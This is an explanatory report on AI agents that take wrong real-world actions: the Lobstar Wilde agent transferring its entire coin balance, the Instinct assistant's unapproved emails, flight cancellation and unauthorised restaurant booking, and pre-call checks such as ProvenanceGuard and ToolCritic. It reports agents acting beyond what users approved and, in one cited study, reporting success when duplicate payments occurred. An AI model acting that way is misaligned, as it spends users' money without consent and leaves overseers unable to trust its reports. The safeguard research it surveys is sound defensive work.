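2. He started a new session, which removed the old conversation from the model's context, and told the agent to catch up by reading its past conversations.
3. The agent recovered its persona and its habit of giving coins away.
4. An X user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and included a wallet address.
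5. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, read its balance and sent all of it.

The agent chose the right tool, made a well-formed call and sent the money to the intended recipient, but it got the amount wrong. Pash suspected an attack at first but found none. He thought the story about the uncle was made up, but the agent was already giving money to people with similar stories, and the story does not explain why the agent sent so much.

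### Why nothing saved the balance

The crash began with a form error. One of the agent's earlier calls used a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's supplier allows. OpenClaw resends the conversation with each request, so the supplier rejected every later request before it reached the model. Software had correctly caught the form error, but this left the agent unable to continue the conversation, and nothing caught the value error that followed.

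Pash describes three layers of memory in OpenClaw.

| Layer | What it holds | After the new session |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Messages, tool calls and results, with a copy in a transcript file | Empty, though the old file remained on disk |
| Workspace files | The agent's persona, long-term notes, daily notes and advice on tools | Loaded again automatically |
| Memory search | An index for searching those notes by meaning | Still available |

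The third layer only indexes notes in the second, so neither contains a fact that the agent never wrote down. The agent had learned about its 52 million coins from tool results but never wrote that down. *Memory*, in OpenClaw's documentation, warns that the model only "remembers" what gets written to disk.

OpenClaw has a routine for saving such facts. When a conversation gets too long, the program compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary. Just before that, it runs a memory flush, a hidden turn in which the model writes anything important to its files. According to OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive*, which describes a later version, the flush is set to start 4,000 tokens before compaction. For a model with a 200,000-token context and 20,000 tokens in reserve, compaction would start at 180,000 tokens and the flush at 176,000. A malformed message triggers neither the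 flush nor compaction. Pash tried to compact the conversation by hand, but the summary also needs a successful call to the model, so he got the same error.

The flush might not have helped. The model has to decide what is important, and Pash writes that the balance didn't seem worth writing down. In the later version, the program also skips the flush on heartbeat turns, which are scheduled to keep an agent going when nobody has messaged it.

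Pash's account overstates how much information the agent lost. The agent relearned its habits by reading the old transcripts, and he says its earlier balance checks were in the same conversation, so the wallet's balance was probably in a file the agent had open. The agent missed it, perhaps because Pash had asked it to pick up where it left off, not to check what the wallet held.

### The missing subtraction

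To find out how many coins it had bought, the agent needed two readings:

amount bought = balance after − balance before.

It took only the second. At Pash's valuation of $450,000, each coin was worth about 0.86 cents, so $300 would buy roughly 35,000. The calculation should have looked something like this:

52,439,000 − 52,404,000 = 35,000.

The agent instead used the wallet's full balance, 52,439,000, as the amount bought, which would be right only if the wallet had held no LOBSTAR before the purchase. The new coins made up less than 0.1% of that balance.

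Pash blames the character limit for the loss, but the limit explains only why the agent no longer had the earlier balance in its context. The agent could have read the balance again before buying, which would have been more reliable than remembering it, since each purchase or gift changes the balance. It also had enough information to notice the error, because buying 52 million coins for $300 would have meant a price about 1,500 times lower than the market price.

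### A slipped decimal point?

Some press reports gave a different explanation. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent intended to send 52,439 coins and sent 1,000 times as many. The smaller number is plausible as a gift because it would have been worth $250 or $450, depending on which valuation of the wallet is right, and the request was for about $320.

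Unit errors of this kind are also easy to make on a blockchain, where software stores balances as whole numbers of a coin's smallest unit. SOL has nine decimal places and many other coins on its network have six. An agent that used the wrong number of decimal places to convert an amount would be off by a factor of 1,000.

This theory doesn't explain why the agent sent its entire balance. If the agent had decided to give 52,439 coins and then misplaced the decimal point, the result would have matched the balance only by a remarkable coincidence. In Pash's account, the two match because the agent took the number from the balance. The supposed intended amount may be just the real transfer divided by 1,000.

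The two explanations may both be partly right. The agent could have misread its balance as 52,439 coins, assumed that was the amount it had bought, and made the same conversion error in reverse when it sent them. That would explain why such a large number did not stand out. But Pash, who had access to the agent's records, writes that it saw 52 million. His account is better supported, although it quotes the error message from the crash but none of the calls from the transfer, so outsiders cannot check the crucial step.

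The OECD incident monitor's AI-written entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, attributes the transfer to the agent misreading a request for a donation. Nothing in Pash's account supports this explanation. The agent bought roughly what the stranger had asked for, so it seems to have understood the request. A developer who relied on the monitor might try to improve how the agent reads messages rather than how it handles balances.

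### What 52 million coins were worth

Pash valued the coins at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at $441,000, and Sikder and ForkLog at about $250,000. All of these are paper values, the number of coins multiplied by a market price. The price moved quickly, and a price set by small trades is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for 5 percent of the supply at once. The recipient sold within about 15 minutes, according to SolanaFloor, and reportedly got around $40,000, which is 9 percent of the highest estimate and 16 percent of the lowest.

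Pash's loss is harder to state. Strangers had given the agent the coins, and the transfer did not touch his original $50,000 in SOL. If he had sold the coins quickly, he too would presumably have received about $40,000, which seems a fairer measure of the damage than the figure in his title. He might have got more by selling slowly.

The publicity also brought in money through fees on LOBSTAR trading, and the agent's wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, according to Pash. SolanaFloor reports that some traders wondered whether the incident was a stunt. The ledger shows that the coins moved and that the recipient sold them, but not why the agent sent them. The later fees are weak evidence that the transfer was planned, and the crash Pash describes resembles a known fault. SynapseAI, a database of software errors, contains a copy of an OpenClaw bug report in which badly formatted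 tool identifiers make a session impossible to load and even compaction fails.

Pash had no bank or card company to ask for the money back. Once a blockchain network has finalised a transfer, only the recipient can return the coins, so any check has to come before the payment.

### Checks that would have caught it

The amount was so far out that even crude checks would have worked. The limits in this table are invented.

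| Check before sending | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are there enough coins? | 52,439,000 to send, 52,439,000 held | Passes |
| Is the transfer under a cap of $500? | At least $250,000 against $500 | Blocks it |
| Is it at most twice what the person asked for? | At least $250,000 against $640 | Blocks it |
| Does it match the change in the balance? | 52,439,000 against about 35,000 | Blocks it and supplies the right amount |

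A spending cap is the simplest safeguard, because it does not depend on why the agent chose the amount. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses Lobstar Wilde's transfer as an example of a payment that software could check against a registered cap or a list of permitted recipients without establishing anyone's intent. A list of recipients would have suited this agent badly, since its routine was to give money to strangers. The cap also has to be in dollars or SOL, because a cap of 50,000 coins might allow a gift of $50 one day and $500 the next.

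Comparing the transfer with the request would have caught this mistake, but it lets the stranger set the limit, so a request for $450,000 would have passed. Reading the balance before and after the purchase gives the correct amount, unless other coins arrive in between. Using the number of coins the trade delivered, which trading software normally returns, would be safer still.

Other common safeguards would have missed the error. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, describes a wallet agent that checks the current balance before it signs a transfer and refuses if the wallet holds too little. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have passed, since it left the balance at exactly zero. Yin's system also shows the user the amount and destination and waits for confirmation. A user who saw 52 million coins on the screen might well have stopped the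 payment, but Pash's agent was running unattended. For unattended agents, Yin's system replaces confirmation with a check on which kinds of operation the agent may perform, so an agent permitted to make transfers could still have made this one.

Pash had instructed his agent to "make no mistakes", but it needed a limit, because an instruction cannot stop a payment. SolanaFloor reports that he favoured shaping an agent's personality and desires over telling it what not to do. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of the program's maintainers, makes the general point that "prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends permission gates and restrictions on tools.

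### How far one lobster generalises

Lobstar Wilde was an unusual agent because its developer encouraged it to amuse itself, it routinely gave money to strangers, and it held a fortune in coins that nobody had planned for. A single incident also can't show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many agents have restarted and then handled money without trouble.

Much more ordinary agents could fail in the same way. By default, the later version of OpenClaw starts a new session on the first message after 4 a.m. each day, so an agent can lose its conversation without a crash. The same mistake could occur with dollars. For example, an agent that receives a $300 refund to pass on to a customer might read an account balance of $5,300 and send all of it.

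Yin's wallet agent also relied on out-of-date information. It concluded that a user had no account at an exchange and kept saying so after the problem was fixed. In another case, software wrongly reported that a $200 currency swap had failed, and a second attempt repeated the swap. These examples come from a system with 108 real write operations, so they show that state errors occur outside Pash's experiment but not how common they are.

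Some financial firms keep agents away from payments altogether. McKay (2026), in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*, reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Meta's Muse agent from moving clients' money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm had not yet detected and rejected hundreds of agents in any week. No brokerage can block transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet, so whoever sets up the agent has to cap them.

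## Personal assistants that book and cancel: Instinct and the United Airlines ban

Pash set up his own agent and could have capped its payments, but users of Instinct, a commercial assistant that opened to invited testers in August 2026, depend largely on the limits its maker built in. In September, users complained that it had cancelled a flight, incurred a restaurant fee and flooded a booking site with requests. Two months later, United Airlines banned agents of this kind from booking or changing its tickets.

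### An assistant with its own phone number

According to *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with founder Noah Shinn on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Users text it, call it or forward emails to it instead of using an app. It then operates websites, reads the verification codes they send and pays with the user's bank card.

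Shinn used to be a research scientist at Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, according to *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI. The post lists what Instinct can access with a user's permission, including email, messaging apps, calendar, location, device audio and the screen. Users can also connect a credit card, Slack and the password manager 1Password.

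An assistant on the open web, unlike the agent in τ-bench's fictional airline, often has to use the same pages as a person, where a button that cancels a booking has no schema and no label marking it as destructive.

### Three complaints

Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) collects the three booking complaints. It links to a single user's post on X for each of the first two and to a Business Insider report for the third.

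| Complaint | Evidence cited | Kind of error, if the account is right |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct cancelled the flight | Post on X | Write call in place of a read call |
| A man in Los Angeles paid a $200 fee for a restaurant booking he had not authorised | Post on X | Write call without permission |
| The booking site Resy temporarily suspended a user's account after a flood of reservation attempts | Business Insider | Repeated calls, perhaps with no wrong argument |

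The flight cancellation looks like misrouting, but Direct Message News also relays a slightly different version, in which the bot cancelled the flight while trying to display the terms, before it had shown the cost. Some booking sites show the refund only after the customer clicks "cancel". An agent looking for the terms might have opened the right page and then clicked one button too many. In that case, the developer would need to change how the agent handles web pages rather than how it interprets requests.

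Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter on financial technology, describes WebMCP, a draft standard that lets a website offer agents named actions such as "change booking", so that they don't have to guess which button to press. If an airline also offered an action for reading the cancellation terms, an agent could get them without using the cancel button.

The restaurant complaint is harder to classify because "not authorised" could mean several things. The man may never have mentioned a restaurant, or he may have asked only for suggestions. He may also have wanted a table, but on another day or without a fee, which would make this a value error. It is also unclear which fee he paid, because Direct Message News calls it a no-show fee in the headline and a cancellation fee in the text. If it was a cancellation fee, somebody presumably noticed the booking before the meal, but too late to cancel for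 free.

In the Resy case, every attempt may have had the right restaurant, date and party size. Kokane and colleagues list repeated calls as a separate type of error. The user may even have told Instinct to keep trying until a table came free, in which case the agent was following instructions. Resy may also have been objecting to automated access in general rather than to the number of attempts.

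Most of this could be resolved with the logs, which would contain the user's exact words, each click or tool call, and what the page displayed just before the agent acted. They would also show any permission the user had given in an earlier message and might have forgotten. None of these logs is public, so the diagnoses in the table's last column are provisional.

In August, the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking users' concerns about emails and stored data seriously, The AI Downside reports. The company has made no known reply about the bookings.

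### An email sent too soon

The best first-hand account of an unapproved action is in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026). Bhatia was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's press representative, and was still working on the wording when Instinct sent it. In August, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton had described a similar case, in which Instinct sent a harmless email without checking with her. She disconnected her email account.

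Shinn said in the Huxiu interview that Instinct has a gatekeeper system that checks the agent's own actions and blocks hallucinated ones. Such a system might well have let Bhatia's email through, because the recipient was right and the draft was real, so there may have been no hallucination to detect. Bhatia had not approved the email, but a gatekeeper can check for approval only if the software records it separately from the text.

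Bhatia has since told Instinct to always ask for permission. That should help, but agents given a similar instruction in *PersonaCUABench* did not always ask.

### "That thing we did"

Instinct can also handle requests that many of the agents in earlier tests would get wrong. Fintech Brainfood's writer had asked it to book Sunday lunch for the family at a local pub, which required filling in an awkward web form. The writer later asked it in a voice note to move the booking back a day, and it did. The third message was "You know that thing we did? Move it back 90 minutes." Instinct moved the right booking back 90 minutes.

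To do this, Instinct had to guess correctly which booking "that thing" meant (entity binding) and whether "back" meant earlier or later. "That thing" names neither the pub nor the meal, and Instinct has also booked cycling lessons for the writer's daughter, so lunch may not have been the only candidate. Some people use "back" to mean later and others earlier, and a booking form would accept either. The previous change probably helped with both guesses, because it had made the lunch the most recent topic and shown which way the writer uses "back".

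An action gate like Suresh Babu and Indukuri's might have held the request until the writer clarified which booking they meant. Having to clarify would have been a nuisance here, and a wrong guess would have been easy to fix because the writer was watching for the confirmation. Cancelling a flight on an equally vague request would deserve more care.

Other users report similar successes. According to Fintech Brainfood, Sheel Mohnot used Instinct over five days to find a podiatrist covered by his insurance, negotiate an internet bill down from $100 to $60, book an appointment at the motor vehicle office and link two United reservations. Bhatia used it to track flight prices and claim missing airline points, and was surprised by how well it managed most tasks. In *Instinct invite*, Neely (2026) praises its memory and says it is the first such assistant to become part of his daily routine.

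These accounts are no more representative than the complaints. People are more likely to post about a striking success or an expensive failure than about a booking that was slightly wrong. Neely's post includes an invitation link, although he says he has no connection with the company. Even the enthusiastic newsletter says that Instinct "still breaks" and sometimes hands the job back.

### Three complaints out of how many bookings?

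No count or rate of Instinct's wrong bookings appears to have been published. Direct Message News argues that the failures are "the product" rather than edge cases, but three complaints cannot support that claim unless we also know how many bookings Instinct made.

At the end of September, Huxiu put Instinct's transactions at more than $1 billion a year, with about half from travel, or about $1.4 million a day. If the average booking costs $400 (an invented figure), Instinct makes about 3,400 travel bookings a day. An error rate of one in a thousand would then produce three or four wrong bookings a day, so three public complaints in a month could represent a small fraction of the errors.

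That volume does not represent the whole of September, however, because the number of users was growing by 10 to 11 percent a day, which over 30 days would multiply it by about twenty. There may have been far fewer bookings when the three complaints appeared, which would make them more worrying.

Counting news reports does not help either. The AI Downside, SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* and OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, all cover the unapproved August email. SC Media describes one email to one user's contact, while the monitor's AI-written summary refers to "emails", but all three may describe the same message. The monitor's entry dates from August and covers none of the booking complaints.

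### United closes the door

On 11 November 2026, United announced a ban on AI agents making reservations for travellers, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Linking two United reservations, as Instinct did for Mohnot, would now probably break the airline's rules.

A new clause in United's contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they book, prohibits using AI agents "to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other product or service (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). The definition of an AI agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so the ban covers an assistant even if the user approves every purchase. The definition also mentions software that searches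 for flights, and Schlappig warns that the wording could affect tools for finding seats to book with miles.

*AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United can cancel reservations made in breach of the clause. A traveller could therefore lose the seat even if the agent booked the right flight.

Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) reproduces the airline's statement from the CBS report. The statement gives three reasons for the ban, and the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt suggests a fourth, commercial reason. Only one of the four concerns mistakes by agents.

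| Reason | Would a more accurate agent solve it? | Would better protection of passwords and cards solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing account credentials can expose sensitive information | No | Yes |
| Agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend miles | Yes | No |
| Automated check-in could break federal rules | No | No |
| United wants no new intermediary, and bot searches cost money (Harteveldt) | No | No |

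Payment companies have made some progress on protecting credentials. Stripe's Link wallet can give Instinct a one-time card for an amount the user has approved, so the agent never sees the real card number. But the approval request described by Fintech Brainfood shows the merchant and the amount, and the user can't tell from those whether a $300 ticket is for the right Friday.

Like the booking form in the dinner example, which asks for the party size, the check-in form requires a value the agent does not know. Travellers must declare that their bags contain nothing prohibited, and an agent can tick the box to reach the next page without having seen what is in them. It could ask the traveller and pass on the answer, but according to Cross, United's position is that a person must make the declaration directly.

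United's statement says that unintended purchases "may" happen but gives no number. The breadth of the ban also suggests that mistakes were not the main concern, since an airline worried mainly about wrong bookings could have exempted those a customer approves. Harteveldt's explanation fits the wording better. Cross attributes much the same argument to United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, but CBS quotes it from Harteveldt, so it is safer to credit him. Menon (2026), in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*, quotes a related point from JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, who said that airlines are partly concerned that AI intermediaries could eventually ask to be paid.

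### What other companies allow

By early December, no other large airline was known to have imposed a similar ban, but United's competitors have not given outside agents unrestricted access to their booking systems. The table is based on Cross.

| Airline | What outside AI can do | The airline's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| United | Banned from booking, changing or servicing tickets | Not covered in the report |
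| Delta | No partnership that lets it book directly | Delta Concierge books and changes flights once the customer logs in |
| Southwest | A ChatGPT plugin shows flights and leads to the airline's website | Not covered in the report |

Southwest and United are less opposed than Cross suggests if one separates read calls from write calls. Southwest's plugin lets ChatGPT read the list of flights, but the customer apparently still makes the booking on the airline's site. Delta allows write calls, but only from its own agent, Delta Concierge. That agent could still book the wrong day, but Delta would have the logs and could reverse the booking itself.

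OpenAI is reportedly in talks with Expedia and Booking.com about adding AI to their booking process, but no named source has confirmed the details. Outside travel, JPMorgan Chase and Amazon also block agents they have not authorised.

United says it will restrict access through travel agencies and price-comparison sites as well as on its own platforms. This could be hard to enforce, because an assistant with its own computer and phone number can look much like a customer. According to Fintech Brainfood, the website treats the visitor as a bot and blocks it, and the customer thinks the website is broken.

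### What a wrong booking costs

The cost of a mistake often depends on when somebody notices it. Suppose a restaurant charges $50 per person for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, and an agent mistakenly books a table for four at 19:00 on Friday. A user who spots the confirmation at 18:00 on Thursday can cancel for free, but cancelling two hours later costs $200. The restaurant may lose money too if it has turned other guests away.

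Wrongly cancelling a flight can be expensive because the seat goes back on sale. If the airline gives a $200 credit for the old ticket and a new one costs $450, the traveller pays another $250 to rebook. If the flight has sold out, the traveller can't rebook it.

A suspended account costs the user no money directly, but it also stops them from booking by hand. In the Resy case, the user lost access to the whole service, at least temporarily, because of attempts that may not have produced any reservations.

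Airline staff also have to work out whether a cancellation was intended, and restaurant staff have to answer customers who dispute fees for tables they never wanted. Agents can add to this work even when they make no mistakes. Bhatia, for example, had Instinct contact customer support for him. Harteveldt similarly points out that searches cost airlines money whether or not anyone buys a ticket. None of these companies is known to have published what agents' wrong bookings cost it, and the $200 fee is the only amount reported in any of the three complaints.

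Direct Message News points out that a user may learn of an unwanted action only afterwards, from a confirmation email or a charge on a card statement. Instinct can make this check less reliable. It sends Bhatia a summary of important emails every morning so that he doesn't have to go through his whole inbox. If it has cancelled the wrong flight, the summary might present the cancellation as a finished task or leave it out. If Instinct gives a restaurant its own email address instead of the user's, the confirmation may never reach the user's inbox, and the user may not learn of the booking until the fee is charged.

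## Checking a call before it runs: tracing each argument to its source

A confirmation email or card statement reveals a wrong booking only after the booking system has accepted it. Software can catch some mistakes earlier by checking each tool call before the outside system receives it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces one such check, ProvenanceGuard, which blocks a write call if it cannot trace the arguments to the user's words or to an earlier tool result. The term "provenance" comes from fields such as databases, where it means the record of how a result arose from its sources.

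Judging a run afterwards is a poor substitute for checking each call before it runs. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a single wrong argument that satisfied the schema raised agents' error rate by 22 percentage points, and by 44.7 points when the call ran without an error message. Language models that graded the runs detected only a fraction of this increase.

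### A request for $30

She and her colleagues use "misalignment" for any call that departs from what the user meant, without implying malice by the agent. They distinguish three types.

Tool-level misalignment means that an agent chooses the wrong tool. For example, a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, but the agent calls `money_transfer`, which pays Daniel $30. If Daniel would have paid the request, the mistake leaves the user $60 worse off.

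Parameter-level misalignment is a wrong or invented value in a call to the right tool, such as $300 where the user wrote $30.

Interpretation-level misalignment occurs when an agent acts on one reading of a request that has several. For example, a user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it. The user might have wanted to decline it, or only to be told about it.

### From the argument back to its source

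When an agent proposes a call, ProvenanceGuard works through these steps:

1. It lets read calls through and examines only write calls, relying on labels from the tool's developer.
2. A language model compares the tool's description with the agent's plan for this step and judges whether the tool suits the plan.
3. The model picks out the arguments that ought to have a source. A recipient or an amount should, but the body of an email is new text, so the check skips it.
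4. For each argument that needs a source, the model looks for evidence in the user's request and in earlier tool results. It also judges whether the whole call would do what the plan says.
5. A model that cannot see the proposed call works out which actions the request and history would support. If there is more than one, the call fails.

At the first failure, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user to confirm or clarify. A value does not have to match its evidence word for word. For example, if a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, that supports a payment of $1,700.

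Applied to the dinner with Alex, the fourth step should give these results.

| Argument | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `"time": "20:00"` | The user's "8" | Passes |
| `"date": "2026-12-11"` | "Friday" and today's date | Passes if today's date is available |
| `"party_size": 4` | The search result | Passes |
| `"party_size": 2` | None, unless "dinner with Alex" counts | Should fail |
| `"booking_id": "BK-4471"` | The search result | Passes |
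| `"booking_id": "BK-4519"` | The same search result | Probably passes, though it is the wrong booking |

ProvenanceGuard could raise a false alarm over the date, because it reads the request, the tool descriptions and the earlier calls, but not the developer's standing instructions, where many applications put today's date.

A record of these links would also be useful after a mistake, because it could show whether an assistant took a wrong date from a web page or made it up. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends connecting each argument to its source and each result to its later uses.

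The second step has a gap that could let the $30 payment through. If the agent's plan is "request $30 from Daniel", `money_transfer` does not suit it and the call fails the check. But if the agent has misread the request and plans to send Daniel $30, the tool suits the plan, and both "Daniel" and "$30" appear in the user's words. She and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but kept the agent's own plan because working out a second one would take time and might conflict with a correct plan.

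### Misses, false alarms and cost

She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on recorded runs from two sources. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, supplied 62 runs with a wrong write call and 326 successful ones. For the other runs, they had GPT-5 carry out Agent-SafetyBench requests that lacked necessary information. Two of the researchers labelled 148 of these runs as misaligned and 34 as acceptable.

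Each of eleven models was tested as the checker. For comparison, each model also judged the calls using a single prompt that defined the three types, and again using a longer single prompt that explained how to trace sources.

| Average over 11 models | Simple prompt | Prompt on tracing | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, incomplete requests | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
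| Acceptable runs stopped, incomplete requests | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, office tasks | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The near-perfect detection rate applies to requests with missing information, where almost any action is a guess. On office tasks, which include more ordinary mistakes with tools and values, ProvenanceGuard missed nearly a fifth of the bad runs. The rise in false alarms from 10.9 to 14.5 percent is not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

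For strong models, the main benefit was fewer false alarms. On office tasks, GPT-5 stopped 45.2 percent of successful runs with the simple prompt but only 13.2 percent as part of ProvenanceGuard. The share of bad runs it missed rose from 2.3 to 7.4 percent.

The number of needless stops per mistake caught depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 office runs go wrong. At the average rates, ProvenanceGuard would stop 41 of them and 124 of the good runs, or about three needless stops for each mistake caught. The simple prompt would stop 34 bad runs and 296 good ones, or nearly nine for each mistake caught. Some of the stops counted as needless may be sensible, because WorkBench counts a run as successful even if the request was unclear and the agent guessed right.

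ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls per run. On four commercial models it cost about 1.1 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the simple prompt. That cost is small next to a $200 restaurant fee. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it took 2.9 seconds, a delay that a caller on the phone would notice.

### A critic trained on mistakes

Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained a small critic model to review everything an assistant is about to send, including replies without a tool call. If the critic finds a mistake, it writes an explanation, and the assistant gets one chance to revise. The critic looks for eight types of error, illustrated here with a user who wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle.

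| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Searches for flights |
| Premature call | Searches before the user has given a date |
| Wrong required argument | Searches from Tacoma |
| Wrong optional argument | Excludes journeys with transfers, unasked |
| Misread result | Reports that a successful booking failed |
| Confirmation without a call | Replies that the ticket is booked without booking it |
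| Hesitation | Has all the details but asks about hotels |
| Invented information | Lists buses and fares without searching |

ProvenanceGuard could not detect the last four, because it examines calls and these faults lie in the assistant's replies.

Hamad and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one mistake into each of 2,400 correct dialogues and explain it. They added 2,400 dialogues without mistakes and trained Llama 3.1 8B as a critic on most of the combined set. On dialogues held back for testing, the critic found about 90 percent of the mistakes, and about 80 percent of its warnings were correct.

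The researchers then tested the critic on real mistakes by three assistants. With the critic's feedback, the share of dialogues in which Claude 3 Sonnet made every necessary call correctly, with no needless write calls, rose from 14.2 to 27.9 percent. The share reached only 16.6 percent when Claude reviewed its own work, and 20.0 percent when the critic named the type of error without explaining it. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 gained less and stayed below 11 percent. All three assistants are old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes for the critic to find. In a sample that the researchers read, 27 percent of Claude's revisions after feedback fixed an error, but 7 percent made a correct reply wrong.

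Hamad and colleagues designed the critic for the 40 tools in its training data, and it may recommend the wrong tool when the right one is outside that set. In one of their examples, a user confirmed that the assistant should set an alarm for 6:30 pm, and the assistant said it had done so but had not called any tool. The critic correctly flagged the missing call, but the researchers say it recommended `AddEvent`, a calendar tool, instead of `AddAlarm`, which it had not been trained on. The paper contradicts itself here, because the critic output it prints names `AddAlarm`. If the researchers' description is right, an assistant that followed the advice exactly would have added a calendar event instead of setting the alarm.

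Another illustration in the paper shows a user travelling from Vancouver to Seattle, but the call searches for buses from Seattle to Vancouver. The only problem noted in the explanation is the limit on transfers. Software that only searched the conversation for each value would also miss the reversed cities, because the user mentioned both.

### Rules, previews and keys

Checking a call with ordinary software instead of a language model is fast and gives consistent results. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured such checks on operating system commands. Checking the syntax and the program's name caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Checking the options as well caught 95.8 percent of errors but also rejected 10 percent of valid commands.

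A business rule is a condition that every call must meet, such as no booking in the past. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn the written policy of τ²-bench's airline into rules that software enforces. The share of an agent's write calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. Under a more lenient reading of the policy's confirmation requirement, the starting share was 36.8 percent. The agent made almost as many permitted write calls with the rules (113) as without them (119), so the rules seem to have removed mostly forbidden calls.

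Writing the rules is the harder part. The model turned the instruction to authenticate customers before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Automatic tests removed or repaired such faults, and only 10 of the 79 draft rules for the airline remained.

Enforcing rules also helps only agents that would otherwise break them. In Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, enforcing an airline's policy raised one large model's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to a smaller model that seldom broke the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes the same policy as 14 rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Even with proofs, a call can follow every rule and still book this Friday when the user meant next Friday.

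A preview shows what a call would change without changing anything. For BK-4519, it would show Alex Chen's booking moving from 18 to 11 December and growing from two people to four. The name and the extra guests are clues that `"BK-4519"` alone does not give, but a person or program still has to compare them with the request. The preview also has to include side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a calendar task in which an agent might send outside partners meeting invitations that the user did not ask for.

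A preview can go out of date before the call runs if, for example, a guest cancels or the restaurant corrects a spelling in the booking. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a check on the record's version number would react to both changes, although only the cancellation affects whether the action is still right. *Cordon* (2026) describes the opposite risk with later checks, which reveal more of an action's real effects but may come too late to prevent them.

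An idempotency key prevents a different mistake, carrying out the same request twice. The key is a unique label that the agent attaches to a payment, and the service executes at most one request with that label. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), for 24 hours a repeated key returns the first result instead of running the call again.

Suppose an agent pays a $45 deposit and the connection times out. It checks the list of charges, finds nothing and pays again. If the first request was only delayed, the user pays $90. Checking more carefully cannot solve this, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives. An agent that always retries lost payments will therefore sometimes repeat a delayed one.

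*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action when they retry it, using simulated services and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. Letting every write call accept a key lowered the overall rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. Agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs with duplicates.

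How the key is computed also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a block of time. If the agent rewords a payment note before retrying and the software computes a new key, the service processes the retry as a new payment. A user who wants two identical gift cards within the same block of time, however, might get only one.

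The table compares the checks on seven faults, judging from how each works rather than from measured rates.

| Fault | Tracing | Trained critic | Business rule | Preview | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented party size | Usually | Usually | No | Shows it | No |
| Date in the past | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Shows it | No |
| Cancelling instead of moving | Usually | Usually | No | Shows it | No |
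| The other Alex's booking | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Shows it | No |
| A time the user has withdrawn | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Shows it | No |
| "Done" without any call | No | Usually | No | No | No |
| The same payment sent twice | No | No | If a rule limits payments | No | Yes |

### The other Alex's address

Suppose a user asks an agent to "email Alex about the launch", and the agent fills in the address of Alex Kumar in customer success instead of Alex Chen on the launch team. It copied the address correctly from a contact search, so the address has a source. Whether ProvenanceGuard stops the email depends on what else is in the context.

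- If the search returned both people and nothing connects either to the launch, the fifth step finds two possible emails and blocks the call.
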